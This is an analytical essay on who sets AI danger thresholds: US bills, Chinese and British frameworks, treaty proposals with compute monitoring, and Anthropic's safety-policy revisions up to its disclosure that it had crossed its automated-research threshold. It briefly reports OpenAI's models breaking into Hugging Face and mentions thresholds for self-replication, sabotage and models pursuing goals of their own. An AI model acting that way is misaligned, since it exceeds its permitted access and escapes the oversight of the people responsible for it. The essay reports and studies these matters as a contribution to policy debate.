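Secrecy damages the argument from legitimacy most. Voters cannot object to a level of risk they have never seen, and a court has little to compare a decision with. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had still not published the framework. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reported that groups led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to ask for its parameters, and that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration was still refusing in early November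 to release the information.

Critics of the arrangement disagree about what should replace it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told Fortune that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and said it was more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach. They agree, however, that a government can write rules that are harder to check than a company's published framework.

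### Who would set the thresholds in Congress

On 16 September a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published, the coalition asks that any federal law empower "the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. It also wants compulsory independent audits and federal standards that states are free to exceed. It calls these the minimum conditions for a federal framework, but it does not propose any levels or say how much risk is tolerable.

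By December there were several competing proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table also includes two other plans from October.

| Proposal | Who would decide what is too dangerous | How the decision would take effect |
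|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Mainly developers, since it sets no binding federal safety standards; the regulator could still block a model | Evaluations and a power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | The regulator | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | The government, with evaluators inside the companies | A power to block models and to require limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for models' unintended actions |
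| Senator Maria Cantwell's principles | The federal government, through mandatory standards | Continuous independent testing and accountability for developers |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress, which would write the amount of harm into law; a judge would apply it | The Commerce Department asks a court to block a release |

The FRONTIER Act is the clearest case of public oversight without public levels. According to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, the version that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July would require "large" developers (those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years) to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year. Under the bill's text, U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed assessors would judge whether the frameworks of "very large" developers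 are adequate. This is an advance on California's law, which doesn't require any official to find a threshold convincing. But without a federal standard, each assessor must decide for itself what is adequate, and two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) gave the July version a mixed review.

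The MONITOR Act would give the government the decision by requiring approval, a form of licensing. This would bring consistency only if the regulator wrote down its reasons. Any power to block a model implies some threshold, and if officials don't state it, developers have to infer it from past decisions, as they did after June. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the unsigned hazard-scale proposal, because both would put government staff inside companies. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, three times as long as the hazard-scale proposal allows for publishing the levels.

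*Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) sets out six principles from Senator Cantwell, the committee's leading Democrat. They call for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Such principles settle who has authority but not where to set the levels. From the libertarian side, Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, replied that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only as a single law that replaces the states' rules. The federal level would then be both the minimum and the maximum, so a weak level would do more damage.

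Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that a group of senators was debating another approach in September, whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such a duty needs no levels at first. Officials and courts would decide case by case what is reasonable, which is flexible but gives developers little warning.

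Anthropic's draft bill contains the most specific threshold. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, describes a power to block any release that poses an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California's law uses similar figures to define which risks a company must address, while the draft would use them to justify blocking a release. Neely credits Anthropic with proposing a test that a court could enforce, but warns that companies tend to set standards they can meet. The full draft is unpublished, and he expects the definitions and the burden of proof to matter more than the figures.

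The draft, as Neely describes it, gives an amount of harm but no probability, so a judge would have to decide how likely a harm must be to count as "imminent". Suppose a model adds one chance in 1,000 per year of an engineered pandemic that would kill a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, 20 times the figure in the draft. A judge could still refuse to block the release, because the pandemic will probably not happen this year or next. A statute that included both an amount of harm and a probability would let elected legislators decide how likely is too likely.

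These plans would lead to different results in the earlier example of two developers with different biological thresholds. Developer B compares its model only with rival models and releases it without new filters. Under the FRONTIER Act, B's threshold would stand unless an assessor or the regulator objected. Under the MONITOR Act, B would have to persuade the regulator before release. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge instead, so any doubt about the evidence would favour B. Only mandatory standards like those Cantwell and the coalition want could require A and B to use the same comparison from the start.

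### Grading in China and the gaps in Britain

China's government takes a different approach to grading in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding guidance from a national standards committee. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), Version 3.0, issued in September 2026, separates risks that arise within the technology, risks from its applications and wider derivative risks, and adds a framework for managing AI agents.

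The grading principles are in the framework's first appendix. In version 2.0, published a year earlier, they placed risk in one of five tiers, from low to "especially major", based on where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely people use it. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) notes that AI applications for designing pathogens fall into the top two tiers.

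These principles apply risk levels to applications, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are based on a model's abilities. Under the principles, the same model could be low-risk as a school tutor and "major" as a tool for designing viruses. Considering the setting and the number of users is clearly useful because the harm a model does depends heavily on who can reach it. But a general-purpose model has no fixed application, and a user can apply it to biology even if its developer intended it for tutoring. Someone also has to set a threshold for each factor, such as how many users make a system large-scale. For the most dangerous abilities, a government would probably need to grade the model first and its applications afterwards.

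*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of British MPs, identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The first is the need to "define the harms and acceptable risks", and the second is the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to models. It also lists the need for independent checks on safety claims, a power to stop dangerous activity, and stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse. The American review appears to leave out such releases.

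Britain therefore has expert testers who have no legal power to demand access to a model, while the European AI Office has legal powers but too few staff. More money or another statute could fix either weakness, but Parliament would still have to define acceptable risk before AISI could turn that definition into thresholds and tests.

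## Can countries agree on common levels?

A government can regulate the developers within its reach, but models and the harm they cause cross borders easily. If Moonshot AI publishes a model's weights in China, a fraudster in Brazil can download them the same day, whatever rules the US or UK sets for its own companies.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent proposals for international rules and finds three main reasons behind them. No country can keep AI's harms inside its borders. Competing governments may neglect safety. And checking who is training large models takes cooperation, because the supply chain for AI chips spans many countries.

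Governments also worry that strict rules will drive developers abroad. Such moves would weaken a national law but might not make it useless. Suppose a country has ten similar developers, each adding one unit of risk a year, and a new law cuts each developer's risk to 0.2 units. The total falls from 10 to 2. If four developers move to a country without rules, the total is 5.2, so the law still removes almost half the risk. The law does less to prevent deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose a model from one of the four developers that left.

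A country can reduce this problem by applying its rules to every model offered in its market. The EU's AI Act covers any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company trained it. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* proposes something similar for the United States. Cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face could host a foreign open model only after it had passed American safety tests, and China might copy the system or rely on its results. This would make unsafe models harder to find, but controlling copies on servers elsewhere, or models that a foreign developer uses only internally, would still require the other country's agreement.

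### Agreeing on words

Countries could agree on a vocabulary for describing dangerous AI, methods of measuring it, or binding limits. A vocabulary is the easiest to agree on, because a government can adopt a common definition without restricting any company.

Even so, the basic terms are unsettled. In February 2025, Britain's AISI and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, held talks on thresholds at the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the OECD's account, there are no universally accepted definitions of the different types of threshold. Some people use "capability threshold" to mean an ability together with the safeguards it calls for, while others mean the ability alone. A model with a dangerous ability and excellent filters has plainly crossed a threshold defined by ability alone, but two officials using the broader definition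 could disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold.

The participants included Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, SaferAI, the EU's AI Office and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. They warned against groupthink about which dangers matter, and against holding every danger to the same standard when the evidence is much better for some than for others. They disagreed about how much the AI industry can borrow from older industries. Some said the risks of frontier models are hard to estimate because the models are new, keep changing and have no single purpose. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it. The participants left questions open and proposed no levels.

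A common vocabulary would also have to connect systems that grade different things. China's guidance mainly grades applications, while American developers grade models. Officials could draw up a table of rough equivalents without changing either system, but two countries that both call a model "high-risk" may still have tested it in very different ways.

### Testing the same models

Shared measurement is harder because the most important tests require access to companies' secrets and sometimes to dangerous knowledge, but close allies have made progress. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before either version was released. Scholefield and colleagues take this as evidence that public bodies can audit models and share what they learn across borders. In July 2026 the two governments' testers also jointly examined Kimi K3,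 a Chinese model.

A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, began work in November 2024 with members from nine countries and the European Union. In its first joint exercise, several institutes tested one open model, Meta's Llama 3.1, on general knowledge, command of different languages and tendency to invent answers. These are sensible subjects for checking whether two laboratories get the same score on the same test, though none is a catastrophic danger.

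Weapons tests are harder to share. They may require security clearances and deep access to a model's inner workings, which a government may grant only to its own institute. Other countries would then have to accept that institute's results. Britain, for example, might have to rely on an American finding that an American company's model is below a threshold, even though the American government has an interest in that company's success. Joint tests of open models could make such findings easier to accept. If two institutes get similar scores on a model that both can examine freely, each has more reason to trust the other's work on models it cannot examine itself.

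Measurements also have to convince the government that is more reluctant to act, and rival governments are unlikely to stop a valuable project because a model scored well on a quiz. Scholefield and colleagues describe researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model is probably safe in a given respect if it fails a test for that dangerous ability, but may not be dangerous if it passes. Righetti suggests starting from evidence that would clearly persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a biological weapon with a model's help, and then designing practical tests that approximate it.

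### What the experts wanted

The most detailed evidence on shared thresholds comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Oxford, GovAI and the OECD. In autumn 2024 they sent 98 statements to 379 experts, most of them members of an OECD network and the rest prominent AI researchers. 166 experts took part, and 116 finished the survey.

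| Statement | Average answer, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Governments should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people should set them | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies should set them together | −0.03 |
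| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

The experts agreed much more about the qualities of a good threshold than about where to set one. They opposed a single limit for unacceptable risk (−0.67), were neutral on having two tiers of risk threshold (0.02) and gave only mild support to having more than two (0.50). They also agreed that nobody yet knows which safeguards are adequate for which abilities (1.13). A country that proposed four levels, each with its own list of safeguards, could therefore cite this survey in support of common thresholds, but the survey offers very little support for those particular levels and safeguards.

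Respondents from private companies and other respondents disagreed most about using training computation to choose which models deserve a closer look. Company respondents leaned against it (−0.17), while the others leaned in favour (0.79). They also split over whether open models should have separate thresholds, with company respondents against (−0.42) and the others in favour (0.52).

These results provide little evidence about whether governments would agree. About two-thirds of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that the questionnaire's many statements about thresholds may have suggested to respondents that thresholds are desirable. In a separate public consultation with open questions, only one of 45 participants called for global harmonisation, although none of the questions asked about it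 directly.

### A treaty with a power to pause

Binding limits are the hardest to agree on, because a government that accepts them may have to stop its own companies. Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning research group, propose a "conditional AI safety treaty". It is conditional because developers could continue if they passed the required audits. It would work as follows:

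1. **A filter.** The treaty would regulate every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. National AI safety institutes would choose the figure, revise it and decide whether to add other measures.
2. **Model audits.** Institutes or other public bodies would test these models at intervals during development, with access to at least some of their inner workings. They could also require a safety case showing that risks are below quantified levels.
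3. **A pause.** If the institutes were not satisfied that the risk was acceptable, the country concerned would have to make the developer stop. The risks include misuse, malfunction and loss of control.
4. **Company audits.** Accredited private auditors would examine each developer's security, its risk management and its safety culture, meaning whether staff treat safety as a priority.
5. **Reporting.** Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much computation each one uses.

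The treaty would cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it could work only if the United States and China both joined.

The conditional treaty proposal leaves its computation threshold open. The earlier proposals it reviews set the threshold anywhere from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Some add higher thresholds. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge would allow only an international laboratory to develop models above 10<sup>23</sup> operations and would ban any above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Every model that California's law covers exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so Bilge's treaty would prohibit all of them. The conditional treaty has no such ban and does not exempt an international laboratory.

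This design sets a common threshold for scrutiny but no common level of danger. The institutes would decide which risks are unacceptable, although that is a value judgement and their expertise is in testing. Governments could address this by writing a risk limit into the treaty and leaving the institutes to measure risk against it. They would also need a rule for disagreements between institutes, because the proposal does not settle whether a developer would have to pause if the American institute were satisfied with an American model and the Chinese institute were not.

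### Checking for hidden training runs

Treaty drafters like computation as a filter partly because it leaves physical traces. Scholefield and colleagues list four ways to look for them, from most to least feasible: tracking chip sales through customs and financial records, finding data centres by satellite and electricity use, inspecting sites, and building monitoring into the chips. Inspections could be routine or follow a specific suspicion, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Monitoring inside chips needs more research, and governments might have to replace or modify the chips already in use.

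These methods work better on larger training runs. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days and draw some 40 megawatts, which would be hard to conceal. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need only 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts over the same period. One chip could complete a run of 10<sup>21</sup> operations, the lowest threshold in the review, in about a month. A lower threshold therefore covers more models, but inspectors would miss more of them. This problem grows as training techniques improve, because developers can reach the same ability with less computation.

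Critics doubt that governments will sign such a treaty soon. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who point to the rivalry between the United States and China, the different approaches of Washington, Beijing and Brussels, and the time it takes to negotiate and ratify treaties. These researchers would strengthen the existing mix of summits, standards bodies and voluntary codes, in which different countries join different initiatives. Scholefield and colleagues reply that voluntary measures are not enough because the danger is too severe and crosses borders too easily. They concede that support for a treaty may come only after people see concrete harm, so they want incident reporting, company audits and checks on cloud customers to start now.

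The two camps agree on much of what to do over the next few years. Voluntary cooperation can produce common terms and tests, and it may be enough if each government is willing to be careful once it trusts the others. But it cannot penalize a government that gains by being lax. Robert Trager and colleagues, whose proposal is also in the review, would use trade restrictions as the penalty. An international body would certify countries whose rules meet its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. This approach is consistent with research cited by Scholefield and colleagues, which found that treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement. The threat would be weaker against the United States or China, however, because their developers have enormous markets at home.

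### Lessons from banks and airlines

Banking has the kind of common minimum standard that advocates want for AI. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, was founded in 1974 and published its first capital rules in 1988. They required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. The committee has no legal power, so each country writes the rules into its own law, enforces them on its own banks and may set stricter ones.

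Governments moved faster in aviation, where they signed the Chicago Convention in 1944 and it took effect in 1947. The convention has a United Nations agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, adopt standards that national authorities enforce. A country that departs from a standard must notify the agency, and other countries can refuse to recognise certificates that fall below the minimum. The trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues propose would put similar pressure on governments.

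In both aviation and banking, an international body writes the standard and national regulators enforce it. AI safety institutes could copy this arrangement without waiting for a world regulator. Numerical limits like aviation's are harder to copy because AI has few past incidents to learn from, which participants in the Paris talks saw as a main obstacle. Agreement may also be slow, since the first Basel rules took 14 years, more than four times as long as AI developers have been publishing safety frameworks.

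### Where governments stood in December 2026

| Initiative | Main content | Does it set levels? |
|---|---|---|
| G20 innovation ministers' statement, September 2026 | National policies and better methods of measuring AI | No |
| Manchester Compact, which Britain wants to agree in 2027 | Four broad guardrails | Not so far; AISI was preparing standards for discussion |
| US–China dialogue, November 2026 | Exchanges on testing, and a channel for warnings about serious incidents | No public threshold for a warning |
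| Trump and Xi on military AI, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | No, only a principle |

The British plan is the most ambitious of these. On 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact", which Andy Burnham hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should have confidence that AI serves good purposes and is kept from bad actors.

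None of these guardrails specifies an ability or an amount of risk, so an independent expert would have no common standard to check a developer against. AISI's standards could provide one. The Prime Minister's Office promised details before the G20 leaders' meeting in Miami in December and offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

The United States, which holds the G20 presidency in 2026, wants much less. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that it would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. In a statement agreed in North Carolina that month, G20 innovation ministers called on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty". They also encouraged members to advance "measurement science for AI", which leaves room for common tests but not for common limits. The statement says that consumers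 will determine which models best meet their needs. Consumers may be able to judge how useful a chatbot is, but they have no good way to judge the danger a model poses to other people.

Britain also plans to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This could delay the definition of acceptable risk that British MPs called for in November, because Britain would be waiting for other countries even though the G20 statement leaves each country to write its own rules. Passing its own law first could instead help the negotiations by giving other governments a worked-out threshold to accept or criticise.

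*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that in September technology chief executives urged the United Nations to act. Companies cannot commit governments, so their appeal can lead to common levels only if member states negotiate them. UN members have already agreed to create an independent scientific panel on AI, which Scholefield and colleagues see as a promising way to build shared understanding of the risks.

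Any binding limit would depend on the United States and China, whose talks have so far focused on sharing information. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on an alert system in September. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for a dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries would exchange ways of testing advanced models before release and warn each other directly about serious incidents. The Straits Times also reported that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After the presidents met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions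 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest dialogue in which experts exchange practices on cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems, without negotiating an arms-control deal or discussing export controls. It also recommends that technical experts attend alongside senior officials, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. This is a realistic way to begin, although it postpones the question of limits. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that even modest talks face a practical obstacle, because neither government has an institution that can test models and also has authority over national security and diplomacy.

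The alert system may force the two governments to agree on a level sooner than they intend, because each needs to know which incidents call for a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Californian and European rules already differ on whether a company must report a breach that injures nobody, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Washington and Beijing would have to settle the same question. A written answer would give them a common threshold for incidents, though not yet for models.

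## How can levels keep up with changing models?

Any level can go out of date within a year, whoever sets it. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times and published its reasons in a log at the end of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Some revisions fixed rules that did not work, while others relaxed a rule shortly before it would have become burdensome. To tell them apart, it helps to ask when the old rule would have applied and whether anything equally strict replaced it.

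### The first revisions

Anthropic's 2023 policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could pass half of a set of tasks resembling the early steps of copying itself and surviving without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would no longer have to apply them. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the danger, and that these abilities did not require ASL-3 safeguards.

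This change was mostly a correction. No Anthropic model had crossed the old threshold, which covered tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and today it would put nearly every leading model in the same class. But Anthropic also added a threshold for automated AI research and set it much higher. SaferAI complained that the policy had become weaker and vaguer. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical essay from that month, agrees with the complaint about the AI research threshold but not about the security standard, which it considers vague in both versions.

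Anthropic also loosened its testing rules after admitting that it had broken some of them. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. In one field, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin. It dropped the margin and extended the longest interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six. It also stopped asking its board to approve specific tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often.

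Dropping a margin that nobody could measure corrected an error, although it left outsiders without a figure to check. The longer, six-month interval between tests was also reasonable at the time. Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after a model's main training, such as better prompts and tools, were equivalent to a threefold increase in effective compute each year. Six months of improvements would be equivalent to about a 1.7-fold increase (the square root of three), well below the fourfold increase that triggered new tests regardless of the interval.

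*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepts a six-month interval for now but warns that it would become uncomfortable once progress sped up. Progress has since sped up, with Mythos Preview coming only 61 days after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's current policy therefore requires a separate analysis whenever the company releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed. It has 30 days to analyse internal models that pose significantly greater risks.

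In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities do not naturally emerge together, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The argument is sound, because a model can become dangerous in biology long before it can automate research. But Anthropic activated ASL-3 two months later, when the old promise would have required it to define the tests for ASL-4. The company added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes and split its research threshold in two. It could also have written separate tests for each of these thresholds, which would have kept the purpose of the promise without the discrete levels.

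The clearest case of a company lowering a standard as it came due was in May 2025. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to stop. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it had to stop even technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic may be right that insiders add little to the risk, but an outside reviewer should have judged that before the company relied on it.

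### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had expected a crossed threshold to be a clear event that would persuade other companies and governments to act. In biology, its models instead entered what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity", in which the evidence could not show whether the risk was low or high. The evidence was still inconclusive more than nine months after the company activated ASL-3.

Karnofsky concludes that it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent harm and late enough to convince the world. Anyone who writes a single common level has to choose between acting early and acting late. If the level applies when a developer cannot rule out danger, developers will take precautions that may prove unnecessary, and sceptics will call them alarmist. If it applies only after someone has proved the danger, the public may already have been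 exposed for months or years. A regulator could instead set two levels, requiring cheap, reversible safeguards when danger cannot be ruled out and a halt only when it has been proved.

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026: this ambiguity, political resistance to regulation, and the difficulty of meeting the highest security requirements alone. For future abilities, Anthropic replaced lists of controls with a description of the argument a developer should make. It also withdrew a larger promise, still present in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable.

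Karnofsky adds a reason involving incentives. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the upper thresholds, its own policy would have required it to pause or slow down, at great cost and, he thought, with little benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to find that the company's models were below those thresholds. He does not believe this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he expected the pressure to grow. Company leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to build the required security in that time without a pause.

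GovAI at first viewed the rewrite rather negatively but became more positive after studying it. It found that Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards but weakened its promises about future ones, since security at RAND's SL4 was now only a recommendation for the industry. Dropping the pause also made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. GovAI gave this less weight than other critics did because it had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and because the policy already had an escape clause. It still thought Anthropic could have made unconditional promises that were easy to keep, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain ability.

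Other critics were harsher. GovAI reports that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the pause was binding. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay had expected the company to weaken its commitments, and objected more to what they saw as shirking responsibility for winning government regulation. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report Anthropic had produced under the new policy and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, although METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys unreliably. This objection is serious because a policy that relies on arguments instead of fixed rules becomes less strict when it accepts weak arguments.

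The timing also counts against Anthropic, because the rewrite removed a requirement just when the company was struggling to show that it did not apply. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to make a case that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, the new policy removed the threshold. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, so Anthropic did not invent it to avoid this obligation. The company also voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

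A later change to the threshold for novel weapons is easier to defend. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at significant help to expert-backed teams making weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. By April, Anthropic had conceded that, on a literal reading, many models already gave such help. In May it limited the threshold to models that could replace the scarce specialists such a team would need, and lowered the level of damage to one comparable to that of COVID-19. Anthropic did relax one part of a threshold that its models had arguably already crossed, but a threshold that most current models cross cannot be used to identify the dangerous ones.

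### What counts as double the rate of progress

Anthropic has had the most trouble defining the threshold for automated AI research. This threshold is supposed to detect the start of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

| Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or effective compute grows as much in one year as in two average years between 2018 and 2024, about 1,000-fold |
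| March 2025 | The same two tests, now as separate thresholds |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | As in February, but Anthropic makes clear that it means double the rate of progress, not double the productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress, plausibly because of automation |

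In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows ninefold in an ordinary year, from three times as much computing power and methods that use it three times as efficiently. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate would make the yearly gain 81-fold.

AI would have to more than double the speed of research to produce that result. If computing power still grows only threefold, efficiency must improve 27-fold to reach a total of 81-fold, which is three ordinary years of efficiency gains in one. Anthropic's 2024 estimates give a similar answer. Anthropic put yearly growth at about 35-fold, combining 4.2-fold from computing power, 2.8-fold from better methods and threefold from improvements after training. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* calculates that everything except computing power would have to improve 2.7 times as fast. Doubling every researcher's productivity would not be enough, even if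 research sped up in proportion.

In the July version, the rate of progress must be double two baselines: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. If an ordinary year brought a ninefold gain but the best sustained period had brought 15-fold gains a year, the threshold would be 225-fold a year instead of 81-fold. The second baseline prevents a false alarm when progress returns to an earlier peak, but it makes the threshold harder to cross.

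Anthropic's July decision not to count a speed-up that other factors cancel out rests on the possibility that those factors will persist, but they might also end. Suppose a shortage of chips halves the pace of progress and AI doubles it. The measured rate would stay the same until the shortage ended, then double almost at once. The threshold would give warning only if Anthropic predicted this and acted on its forecast.

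Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications, which seems fair because readers had found two different meanings in the February text. The July change is harder to classify because it settled a real question, but in a way that made the threshold harder to cross when the company was already close to it.

### Anthropic meets its threshold

Researchers from METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities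 Index. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

A threshold of two falls well inside that interval, so the measurement could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July, one week after the revised definition took effect, was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold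 by then.

Unreleased models show an acceleration that outsiders would probably have missed. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

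On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, the company reached this conclusion from its forecasts for future models and its "overall rate of progress", not from its observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. That judgment is compatible with the disclosure, which concerned where the company's research is heading rather than a single model.

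Using forecasts is sensible here because test scores lag behind the research that produces them. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But forecasts are harder to check than test results, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Zinner also found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Investors learned about the crossing from a legal filing, and the public had little means of judging its basis.

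The disclosure supports Karnofsky's argument about incentives, since Anthropic admitted crossing its most important threshold less than nine months after it stopped implying that it would pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Critics can fairly reply that Anthropic had by then removed the consequence that would have mattered most. The company's plans for this point include more security research, logging, testing and outside review, but not a halt. Its chief executive did announce a six-week delay in pretraining the same month.

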